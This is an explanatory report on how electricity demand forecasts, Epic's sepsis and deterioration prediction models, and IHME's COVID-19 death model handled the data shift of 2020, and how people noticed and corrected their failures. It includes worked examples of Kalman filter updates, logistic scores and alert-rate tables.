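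The two findings may be compatible, because root-mean-square error ignores direction. A forecast that is 600 MW too high half the time and 600 MW too low the other half scores the same as one that is always 600 MW too high. A forecaster can do little about errors that scatter both ways, but should be able to subtract a constant excess by hand. The months of forecasts that were mostly too high are therefore stronger evidence against New York's manual corrections than the weekly totals for March and April are in their favour.

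A more charitable explanation is that forecasters preferred to overestimate demand because that was the safer mistake. Smith of MISO told Tomich that his organisation's forecasts had been too high while demand fell, and that he worried they would be too low once it recovered, which can threaten the power supply. An operator with that worry might knowingly leave a forecast a little high, but neither of Benatia's studies examines whether New York's operator did.

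### PJM and Great Britain

Brewer's own results for PJM cover only the first five weeks. He matched each hour of 2020 with an hour from earlier years that had similar weather and fell at the same time on the same weekday. Demand from 1 March to 7 April was 10.6% lower than it would have been if the pattern of January and February had continued. PJM's average day-ahead forecast error rose to about 3%. March had the fourth-highest percentage error of any month since the start of 2014, and April, judging by its first week, was on course to have the highest, so the forecast showed no clear sign of improving.

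The cost was probably small, because people use little heating or air conditioning in March. March ranked only 23rd out of 76 months by total megawatt-hours missed. Brewer warned that the same percentage error would cost more in summer.

He also gives reasons why correction might be slow at an organisation full of expert forecasters. Experimenting with a complex model's settings takes staff time, refitting it takes computing time, and conditions might change again before the forecasters finished. Giving more weight to recent days might not help, because data from a locked-down March may be a poor guide to a warmer May. PJM's director of operations planning, Chris Pilong, told Tomich that his staff could see only the net change as people moved from offices to homes, and had to guess at the behaviour behind it.

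Other people in the same article had more confidence in the software. Rob Allerman of Enverus, a company that sells forecasts, described a model that predicted 50,000 MW for 8 a.m. When the actual figure was 45,000 MW, the model lowered its next prediction, and it did so again the day after. Aidan Tuohy of EPRI said such models "do catch up pretty quickly". PJM's record to early April doesn't support this, though a week of April data is very little evidence. As in New York, the published errors are for the whole operation, so we can't tell from them whether the programs, the staff or both were slow to adapt.

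Not every forecast necessarily failed in March 2020, and Great Britain's day-ahead forecast may even have improved. In *Impact of the COVID-19 Lockdown on the Electricity System of Great Britain*, Kirli, Parzen and Kiprakis found that its percentage error fell in the week the lockdown began, although average demand was about 19% lower than in the first week of March. They suggest that a flatter daily pattern was easier to predict, but this is a single week and they caution that many other things affect the error. In the same week, the share of demand that the operator had to balance at short notice rose from 1.5% to 2.2%, apparently in part because wind and solar made up more of the supply.

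### France: what the researchers had to supply

The most detailed test comes from France, where researchers at the electricity company EDF rebuilt the forecasts for the lockdown period using several methods. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) start from the type of model that EDF relied on most, a generalized additive model, which predicts demand by adding up separate effects. These include a curve for temperature, a curve for the time of year, and effects for the day of the week and for demand one day and one week earlier. The researchers fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, on data from 2012 to August 2019.

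From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, this model's mean absolute percentage error (the average size of its misses, as a percentage of actual demand) was 1.39%. In the first month of the lockdown it was 4.83%, nearly all from overestimating demand, and experts at EDF had to correct the forecasts by hand. The model's inputs included the previous day's demand, so its forecasts could partly reflect the drop, but its rules for predicting one day's demand from the previous day's were out of date. Before the lockdown, for example, it had correctly predicted a jump in demand from Sunday to Monday, but under lockdown Mondays were much more like weekends.

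The researchers' main remedy was the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for revising an estimate each time a new measurement comes in. They kept the shape of each curve but gave each effect an adjustable weight. If demand has become less sensitive to the day of the week, say, the filter can shrink that effect without having to learn a whole new model. After each observation, it updates the weights like this:

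θ(new) = θ(old) + [P f / (fᵀ P f + σ²)] × (y − θ(old)ᵀ f)

Here f is the list of effects for that half-hour, θ is the list of their weights, and y is the actual demand, so the last bracket is the forecast error. P measures how uncertain the weights are, and σ² measures the variation in demand that the model can't explain. The fraction in the middle sets how much the filter changes the weights in response to the error. It changes them a lot when they are uncertain, and treats most of the error as chance when they are well established.

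For example, suppose the model's effects add up to 50 gigawatts (GW) and are multiplied by a single weight of 1, so the forecast is 50 GW, but actual demand is 45 GW. Let σ² be 1. If the weight's uncertainty P is 0.0001, meaning the weight is known to within about 1%, the filter corrects a fifth of the error. The weight drops to 0.98, and the next forecast under the same conditions is 49 GW. If P is 0.01, meaning the weight is known only to within about 10%, the filter corrects 96% of the error, and the next forecast is 45.2 GW.

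After years of steady data P is small, which keeps the forecasts stable in normal times but makes them slow to respond in a crisis. The researchers can keep P from shrinking too far by adding a fixed amount to it at each step, so that the weights can always change a little. They can also add a large amount once, so that the weights can change quickly if the earlier estimates no longer hold. They did this for 16 March, the day before the lockdown officially began, because people's behaviour had already changed.

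| Forecast | Sept 2019–15 March 2020 | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, constant weights | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, drifting weights | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Constant weights, plus the date | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Drifting weights, plus the date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
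| Combination without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

With drifting weights, the filter alone cut the first month's error from 4.83% to 3.66%, and adding the date cut it to 2.73%. With constant weights, the filter alone was hardly better than the standard model, but with the date it did almost as well as the version with drifting weights. The date was public knowledge, and it helped less as the filter took in more lockdown data. With drifting weights, it reduced the error by 0.93 percentage points in the first month and by 0.27 points after that.

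The Saturday model was also a person's idea. Charts of French demand showed that weekdays under lockdown had come to resemble Saturdays, and an earlier paper on the same lockdown had treated them as non-working days. American forecasters similarly compared their curves to those of a snow day. On its own, the Saturday model had a larger error than the standard model, but it improved the combined forecast because it predicted too little while the others predicted too much. If actual demand is 52 GW, forecasts of 54 and 48 are both wrong, but an average that counts the 54 twice is exactly right. The researchers' combined forecast weighted a dozen models by how much each had recently helped, and it immediately gave the Saturday model a large weight. Without that model, the combination did worse in the first month than the best single filter. By May, including the Saturday model made the combined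 forecast slightly worse.

The researchers also borrowed from Italy, where the lockdown had started a week earlier. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed and applied the same changes, scaled up, to the French model. For 16 and 17 March, when the filters had little French lockdown data to work with, this reduced the root-mean-square error for the evening half-hour they examined to 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the standard model and 2,674 MW for the filter with the date. The correction was useful for a few days, but leaving it in place would have done harm. Over the second period it did badly, with an error of 6.09%, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

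This is good evidence that people knew things in March 2020 that would have improved the forecasts, but weaker evidence that they improved them at the time. Obst and colleagues ran the test on data up to 7 June, after they had seen how a French lockdown affected demand. To keep to public data, they used actual temperatures rather than forecast ones, so all the errors in the table are somewhat smaller than a working forecaster's would have been. They also don't report how accurate the experts' own corrections were, so EDF's forecasters may have done better than 2.54% or much worse. Settling the question would require comparing their hand-corrected forecasts with those of an automatic filter over the same weeks.

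### A contest after the shock

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 contest that tested people and programs on new data. The organisers gave entrants nearly four years of hourly demand from a city they did not name, where demand averaged about 1,100 MW, roughly what a million people use. For 30 days running, each team had to predict the next day's 24 hours from data up to 8 a.m., and then received another day of actual demand. The predicted days were in January and February 2021. Of the 37 teams that started, 20 finished.

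The organisers' benchmark simply copied the most recent complete day of the same type. Only nine teams clearly beat it. The top five had average errors 20% to 30% smaller than the benchmark's, and the next four had errors at most 10% smaller.

De Vilmarest and Goude, who wrote the French study with a third researcher, came first. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes their method. They again added Kalman filters to ordinary models and combined the resulting forecasts, weighting them by recent performance. The filters reduced the error more than the combining did. A linear model fitted to data up to the end of 2019 missed by 22.8 MW on average, even with a correction for its latest errors. The same model with a filter that allowed large changes in its coefficients missed by 11.2 MW.

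Ten months later, supplying the date of the break no longer reliably helped. With constant weights, it made three of the four types of model considerably worse. De Vilmarest and Goude also tried a newer filter that estimates how fast conditions are changing, so it doesn't need a date. On the linear model, its average error was 11.5 MW, nearly as low as that of the version whose speed they had set from 2020 data.

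Instacart had trained its models on a shorter stretch of past data and DoorDash on a longer one, but Ziel, who came third, used both short and long histories. In *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Ziel (2021) fitted every model eight times, on histories from four weeks to about three years, and weighted each version by its recent accuracy. The versions fitted to short histories adjust quickly to new habits, and those fitted to long ones capture the yearly cycle. Ziel also tried neural networks and similar methods, but dropped them because they did not improve the forecasts.

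All the successful teams whose methods the organisers reviewed used demand from the last few days to refit or update their models, which earlier contests had made impossible by releasing data in large blocks. Three of the top four teams combined forecasts from many models. The contest doesn't show how these methods would have done in March 2020, because the entrants had months of pandemic data to learn from. Farrokhabadi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models would withstand another shock. They also doubt that every grid operator could justify the staff and computing time that such large collections of models require.

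The winners, unlike the grid operators, reported how accurate their forecasts would have been without changes by hand. They kept changing their method during the 30 days. They averaged in a forecast much like the simple benchmark, then removed it two days later because it was making their results worse. On 8 February they relied entirely on the model that had done best over the previous week, then went back to the combination of models the next day. De Vilmarest and Goude wrote that they "should have trusted the aggregation's robustness". Their average error over the contest was 10.84 MW, and they later calculated that it would have been 10.51 MW if they had left their first version alone, even though that version contained a programming mistake.

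The difference is only 3%, from one team in one month. The researchers also lacked people's main advantage, because the rules banned outside data and the city was anonymous. The two of them were mostly reacting to the same recent errors their program already used, and they overreacted. One of their changes had a better basis. They noticed that 5 February had been unusual in each of the last three years, guessed that it might be a local holiday, and cut the midday forecast by about 3.8%. They don't say how much this change helped.

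## April 2020: the sepsis alerts that nurses reported

In April 2020, a program meant to warn nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital of sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, was interrupting them far more often than before. The nurses had no daily check on its accuracy, such as grid forecasters get by comparing yesterday's forecast with yesterday's demand. They complained, and a hospital committee turned the alerts off. Unusually, we know who complained, who decided and roughly how long it took. We are much less certain that the model had become less accurate.

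### From a patient's record to an alert

Sepsis develops when the body's response to a severe infection gets out of control and damages the organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in April 2026, cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, a physician who headed Michigan's committee on clinical AI, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but often can't tell while it is developing.

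Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it is a penalized logistic regression that Epic built from 405,000 patient encounters. A logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 100:

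score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact from the record, such as a temperature or a laboratory result, and each b is its weight in the model. "Penalized" means the fitting procedure keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones.

Epic shows hospital administrators the formula but has not published the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A patient with no warning signs has a z of −4, which gives a score of 1.8. A fever adds 0.6 to z, a fast heartbeat 0.5 and fast breathing 0.4. A patient with a fever and a fast heartbeat scores 5.2, and one with all three signs scores 7.6.

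The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for its inpatients. In the example, a patient with a fever and a fast heartbeat scores just below that threshold, and adding fast breathing takes the score over it. A patient with COVID-19 may well have all three signs without any bacterial infection. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more patients with sepsis.

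### Michigan turns the alerts off

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after first admitting a patient with COVID-19. Nurses had reported too many alerts. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh recalled that the alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable" to the nurses.

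The hospital's committee for overseeing clinical AI made the decision. Because the committee already existed, nurses could take their complaints to it. Nobody has published the date of the first complaint, so we can't tell how much of the three to four weeks nurses took to object and how much the committee took to act. The override required no new model or data. The software kept calculating scores in the background, so researchers could study them later.

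*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the committee decommissioned the model, but Michigan was using the same model for live alerts again before it switched to a newer version in November 2024. It is unclear when the alerts resumed or what persuaded the hospital that they were safe to use.

### Counting alerts at 24 hospitals

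Wong, Singh and colleagues collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems: Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. They aligned each hospital's records by the date of its first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Hospitals set their own thresholds, so these figures show what a common rule would have produced, which may differ from the alerts nurses saw.

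| Week beginning (days from first COVID-19 case) | Share of patients with an alert | Alerts per day | Patients in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 9% | 953 | 10,159 |
| −14 | 10% | 956 | 10,001 |
| −7 | 9% | 894 | 10,189 |
| 0 | 9% | 921 | 9,830 |
| 7 | 11% | 911 | 8,593 |
| 14 | 15% | 1,042 | 6,861 |
| 21 | 21% | 1,363 | 6,634 |
| 28 | 23% | 1,478 | 6,475 |
| 35 | 23% | 1,504 | 6,536 |

Between the first row and the week beginning on day 21, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. At the old rate per patient, 6,634 patients would have produced about 622 alerts a day, less than half the actual number. A nurse looking after five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to about one a day.

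Part of the change came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer of their healthier patients. This raises the share of patients with alerts, but it can't raise the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only 953 a day, and the share would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or whose records looked more like sepsis.

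The share of patients with alerts was visibly rising before Michigan paused the alerts in the fourth week after the first case. In the eight weeks before that case, the share had stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. In the second week, which began on day 7, it was 10.6%, though the number of alerts was still ordinary because the hospitals had fewer patients. In the third week, the share was 15%, and the number of alerts was higher than in any of the previous weeks. An automatic alarm on the share could have gone off that week, or a week earlier if it had been sensitive enough.

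This comparison is rough. The table combines 24 hospitals, and alert rates generally rose at the large ones but moved in different directions at the smaller ones. Michigan's nurses may also have complained well before the committee made its decision. Still, charting one simple percentage would probably have revealed the problem at least as early as people noticed it.

Wong and colleagues don't report whether the other three health systems received similar complaints, raised their thresholds, paused the alerts or changed nothing. A system that kept its alerts on would have been the best available comparison for Michigan's decision.

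### Whether the alerts were wrong

Finlayson and colleagues called the alerts spurious in the New England Journal of Medicine in July 2021 and attributed them to dataset shift. They wrote that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a fever that used to be a useful warning now often meant COVID-19.

Four months later, Wong and colleagues were more cautious. They hadn't measured the model's accuracy, and they wrote that cancelled surgery and sicker patients could explain the higher share of patients with alerts. Singh, who co-wrote both publications, knew the case first-hand, but he was also describing his own committee's decision. Suchi Saria, who also co-wrote the letter, was at Bayesian Health, which later won US clearance for its own sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous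 AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

If the patients were just sicker, only the inputs had changed, and the model may have been working as well as before. But the letter implies that the link between inputs and outcome had changed.

Sepsis itself may also have become more common. Researchers at one of the four systems found that sepsis caused by the virus was more common early in the pandemic, and deadlier, than people had assumed (Brigham and Women's Hospital, *Study Finds SARS-CoV-2-Associated Sepsis Was More Common, Deadly Than Previously Thought*, 2023). Some of the alerts for COVID-19 patients were therefore probably correct, if sepsis includes organ damage caused by a virus.

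We can't tell from the number of alerts which explanation is right. Michigan's researchers found in older data that 12% of alerts were correct. At that rate, about 114 of the 953 alerts before the pandemic would have been correct. After the total rose to 1,363, the share of correct alerts would have been 8% if their number stayed the same, and 38% if all 410 additional alerts were correct.

The letter's view that the model did worse has some indirect support. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had several illnesses at once. Many hospitals came to resemble these in the spring of 2020. But the study compared hospitals with each other, and a hospital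 that has always treated very sick patients may differ in other ways from one that suddenly fills up with them.

A correct alert can also be useless. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals' procedures for responding to sepsis alerts mostly assume a bacterial infection. An alert that sends a nurse to look for one in a patient already known to have COVID-19 may take up time without changing the treatment. The paper adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. So pausing the alerts makes sense as a way to protect nurses' time, whether or not the model had got worse.

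It is harder to establish whether the pause was good for patients, because neither publication compares how quickly sepsis patients got antibiotics, or how many died, before and during it. Michigan could also have raised the threshold until the number of alerts was back to normal, which would have kept the warnings for patients with the highest scores. Neither publication discusses how that would have worked.

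### The cases the model missed

A study that Michigan researchers published in June 2021 seems to make the pause easier to defend. They tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those that US health agencies use, and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

By this test, the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. At Michigan's threshold, the model produced alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

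Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives enough detail to work out how much the alerts could have helped. Out of every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 33. Doctors gave 26 of those 33 timely antibiotics anyway, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for the other 7. Of the 67 patients the model missed, about 40 got timely antibiotics and 27 did not. The model produced alerts in about 38 hospitalizations for each flagged sepsis patient who was treated late.

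If the model was about this accurate in April 2020, Michigan lost little by turning it off, and even less if the pandemic had made the model worse.

The way Epic built the model helps explain these results. Its developers identified sepsis from hospitals' billing codes, dated its start to when a clinician intervened, and included antibiotics among the inputs. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that tested this idea on 77,000 hospitalized adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the study used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but did no better than chance when the study used only predictions from before treatment began.

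Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It told MedCity News that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model, and that Michigan's threshold was low and would produce many false alerts (*Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). Epic also cited two other studies. In one, of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In the other, from Colorado, it was more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score.

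A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at 6 and would have missed more at 8 or 10. The evidence from other hospitals is a stronger objection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that the same ranking measure ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83% in independent tests of the original model. Michigan's result was real, but it doesn't describe every hospital. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

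Epic's director of nursing argued in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model alerted staff to 27% fewer patients than a common older sepsis score. Even if that is true, it does not help a nurse whose alerts have just doubled. Epic did not comment on the 24-hospital study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

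Nurses reported the excess alerts within weeks, but it took a research project to measure the missed cases. One likely reason is that staff see an unnecessary alert and have to respond to it. Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, told MedCity News about a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a rapid heartbeat. The system flagged him for possible sepsis two or three times a day, and Habib thought the warnings made nurses worry that they were failing the patient.

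When the model misses a case, no alert appears. A doctor who recognises sepsis without one treats it and has no reason to check the model's score from an hour earlier. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to report predictions that conflict with their own judgment. This should work well for unnecessary alerts, but staff can hardly do it for missed cases, when they see no prediction to compare with their judgment. The CDC's plan for reviewing Google Flu Trends had the same weakness. Researchers also had to look back to find how the pandemic had affected a model that predicted deaths among cancer patients.

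Michigan's experience is an imperfect test of this idea. The number of alerts changed suddenly in 2020, while the missed cases were an old problem, so the nurses may have noticed a change more readily than a constant fault. A better test would be a shift that suddenly made the model miss more cases without producing more alerts. Staff complaints would probably be a poor safeguard against such a shift.

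### A second Epic model, in use before testing

While Michigan was turning off one Epic model, other hospitals were using another on COVID-19 patients for the first time. Epic had built this second model, the Epic Deterioration Index, before COVID-19 existed. It combines a patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments into a score from 0 to 100. A high score means the patient may soon need intensive care or resuscitation, or may die.

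On 22 April 2020 Epic published *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), in which a doctor in Washington state said the index was "helping save lives". Two days later the health news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index before anyone had shown that it worked for COVID-19 patients. According to a summary in KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), doctors said they couldn't wait the months or years that validation can take.

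Here hospitals chose to rely on the model even though everyone knew the patients were different. That wasn't necessarily reckless, because the new disease often caused respiratory failure and the index already used breathing rate and oxygen levels.

By 18 May, 21 organisations were using the model for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, according to Epic (2020). Epic reported that at Parkview Health, an Indiana hospital group, 75% of the patients with scores in the middle zone eventually went to intensive care, and that the model had shown a high risk more than three hours in advance for over 40% of the patients who needed a ventilator. The second figure also means that up to 60% of those patients did not get that much warning.

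In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) independently tested the index on 392 hospitalizations for COVID-19 at Michigan between 9 March and 20 May 2020. They left out patients who went straight to intensive care. In 103 of the 392 hospitalizations, the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. Michigan calculated the index but did not use it in its treatment protocols, so the scores should have had little influence on the outcomes.

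The index ranked patients correctly 79% of the time. At a high threshold of 68.8, it flagged 14% of the patients, and 74% of those went on to deteriorate, typically about a day later. But it flagged only 39% of the 103 patients who deteriorated, missing about 63. A hospital could reasonably take a high score seriously, but patients with lower scores might still deteriorate. The researchers concluded that the index's low sensitivity limited its use as an early warning system.

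The first results of this test, from 174 patients, were available by late April 2020. This basic check of the model on new patients took about seven weeks from the study's first admission, much less than the months or years that doctors had feared. A hospital with few COVID-19 patients would have needed longer.

Some hospitals did wait before using AI. In KFF Health News' *Coronavirus tests the value of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Ron Li of Stanford Health Care said that Stanford was not using AI to manage its COVID-19 inpatients, because the expected surge hadn't come and there was too little data to test a model. The same article describes a plan to test another model by randomly choosing which patients' doctors would see its alerts. Such a trial would show whether the alerts help patients, which Michigan's test of the index could not show.

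Later results for the index were mixed, even for patients in general. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, analysed more than 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients. The index performed acceptably when they judged each prediction separately, but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole.

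### The newer sepsis model, and who checks it

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. Each hospital trains the model on its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage.

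Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one to the score that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
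|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients ranked correctly | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. At Michigan, these figures imply that it would flag about 19% of encounters and catch 60% of the sepsis cases it was tested on. The old model had flagged 18% of hospitalizations there and caught 33% of sepsis cases. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different definitions and patient groups, but it suggests that the new version finds more sepsis without many more alerts.

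It still produces many false alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The last row of the table shows another limit. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the Michigan researchers had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

The differences between sites also show why a hospital can't just copy another's threshold. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. Training the model on a hospital's own past patients may help with such differences, but it can't prepare the model for a disease that none of those patients had.

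According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Monitoring is also inconsistent across hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI models after putting them into use in 2024. Most of those had no continuous drift detection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that hospitals rarely get funding for such checks and even more rarely have to make them. At a hospital without automatic checks, catching a failure like the one in April 2020 would again depend on nurses complaining and someone listening to them.

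Even a hospital that tracks its models' accuracy can be misled, because clinicians act on the predictions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain that successful treatment can prevent the outcome the model predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would get worse without help, and doctors save 20 of them. The records will show 10 correct predictions out of 100 instead of 30, so the model will look less accurate because the staff responded well.

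Some hospitals now use prediction models to alert staff automatically. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, a high Deterioration Index score notifies the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality was 18% lower with this system. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the result as an association and notes that the teams were also called out more often. If a new disease doubled the number of high scores, the extra calls would go directly to those teams when they were probably already busy.

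## March to November 2020: epidemic models and the outsiders who checked them

In March 2020, hospitals also needed to know how many COVID-19 patients to expect, and governments wanted to know how many people might die. Flu forecasters already had models built on past winters, and dataset shift affected these much as it affected the models used by shops and power companies. Researchers building new models for COVID-19 had almost no past data, so they had to make assumptions instead. The best-known of these models failed because some of its assumptions were wrong.

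### Flu forecasts and changed doctor visits

The CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge called FluSight since 2013, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. It also funded flu forecasting centres at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and at Carnegie Mellon University, where the forecasters call themselves the Delphi group. Flu forecasters often predict the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, which Google Flu Trends also estimated.

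The pandemic changed what that share meant. Suppose a clinic normally has 1,000 visits a week, 30 of them for flu-like illness, so the share is 3%. If patients cancel half of the other 970 visits, the share rises to 5.8%, though no more people are ill. If people with mild coughs also stay at home, the share falls again. Some of the people who do come in with a fever and a cough have COVID-19. A model trained only on past flu seasons can't separate these effects.

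The heads of both centres later wrote a short history of their pandemic work (Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2021). It begins in April 2020, when they launched a shared collection of COVID-19 forecasts, so it doesn't show whether in March Delphi or the other flu forecasters corrected their models by hand or set them aside.

Other researchers had turned to human judgment even earlier. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) reports that, from February 2020, forecasting projects asked experts in infectious disease modelling to predict infections, hospital admissions and deaths. The experts did better than non-experts but still underestimated the impact of COVID-19, even though they knew the situation was new.

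### A curve that falls as fast as it rose

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, released its first COVID-19 model on 26 March 2020. The university's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments had asked for it because they wanted to know when they would run out of capacity, according to Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020). The model projected that US deaths would peak in mid-April and reach 81,114 by August. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House coronavirus task force, said she used it to help persuade President Trump to recommend social distancing until at least the end of April.

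Epidemiologists usually model how an infection spreads. In an SEIR model, they divide the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people, and calculate how quickly they move from one group to the next. IHME's researchers instead fitted a curve directly to deaths. They explain in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that testing varied too much for case numbers to be a good guide, and that death counts were probably more accurate.

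Their technical description, *Appendix B* (2020), gives the formula for the curve:

daily death rate = (pα / √π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

Here t is the day, β is the day of the peak, α controls how quickly deaths rise, and p is the total death rate the epidemic will eventually reach. The formula produces a bell curve. Because (t − β) is squared, the curve has the same height 21 days before the peak as 21 days after it, so predicted deaths have to fall as fast as they rose.

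Suppose a state's daily deaths rise from 10 to a peak of 100 in three weeks. The curve predicts 10 deaths a day three weeks after the peak and almost none after six. Under that curve, about 1,230 people die before the peak and the same number after it. But if restrictions only just bring the virus under control, deaths may fall by a steady percentage each week. If deaths halve every three weeks, the state still has 25 a day six weeks after the peak, and about 3,030 people die after the peak. The two curves can look identical until the peak, so a good fit to the early data doesn't show which is right.

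The researchers predicted the date of the peak from the timing of restrictions. They measured how long each place took, after deaths passed a low threshold, to close schools and businesses, tell people to stay at home and limit travel. At first they relied mainly on Wuhan to estimate how long deaths keep rising after such measures. By 14 April they were using 13 places where deaths had peaked, ten of them in Italy and Spain. They also assumed that any state without all of these restrictions would introduce the rest within a week, and that all the restrictions would stay in place.

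In a sense this is also dataset shift, because the researchers built the model on data from Wuhan and applied it to the United States. But the mismatch existed when they released the model, so critics could object immediately.

### What outsiders found in April

Outsiders objected within five days. Edward Kaplan, an epidemic modeller at Yale, told Nautilus that no part of the United States had restrictions as severe as Wuhan's. He worried that people would see the predicted decline and reopen restaurants and schools. In the same article, Abraham Flaxman of IHME confirmed that his team expected distancing to work much as it had elsewhere, especially in China.

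On 14 April, three epidemiologists published a fuller critique (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020, *Caution Warranted*). They pointed out that researchers had seen very few complete epidemic curves and that the most complete one, from Wuhan's province, relied on suspect death counts. Some countries counted only deaths in hospitals. The model projected the rest of the epidemic from its early rise, which late reports made look slower than it was. A single bell curve also can't show a second wave after restrictions end.

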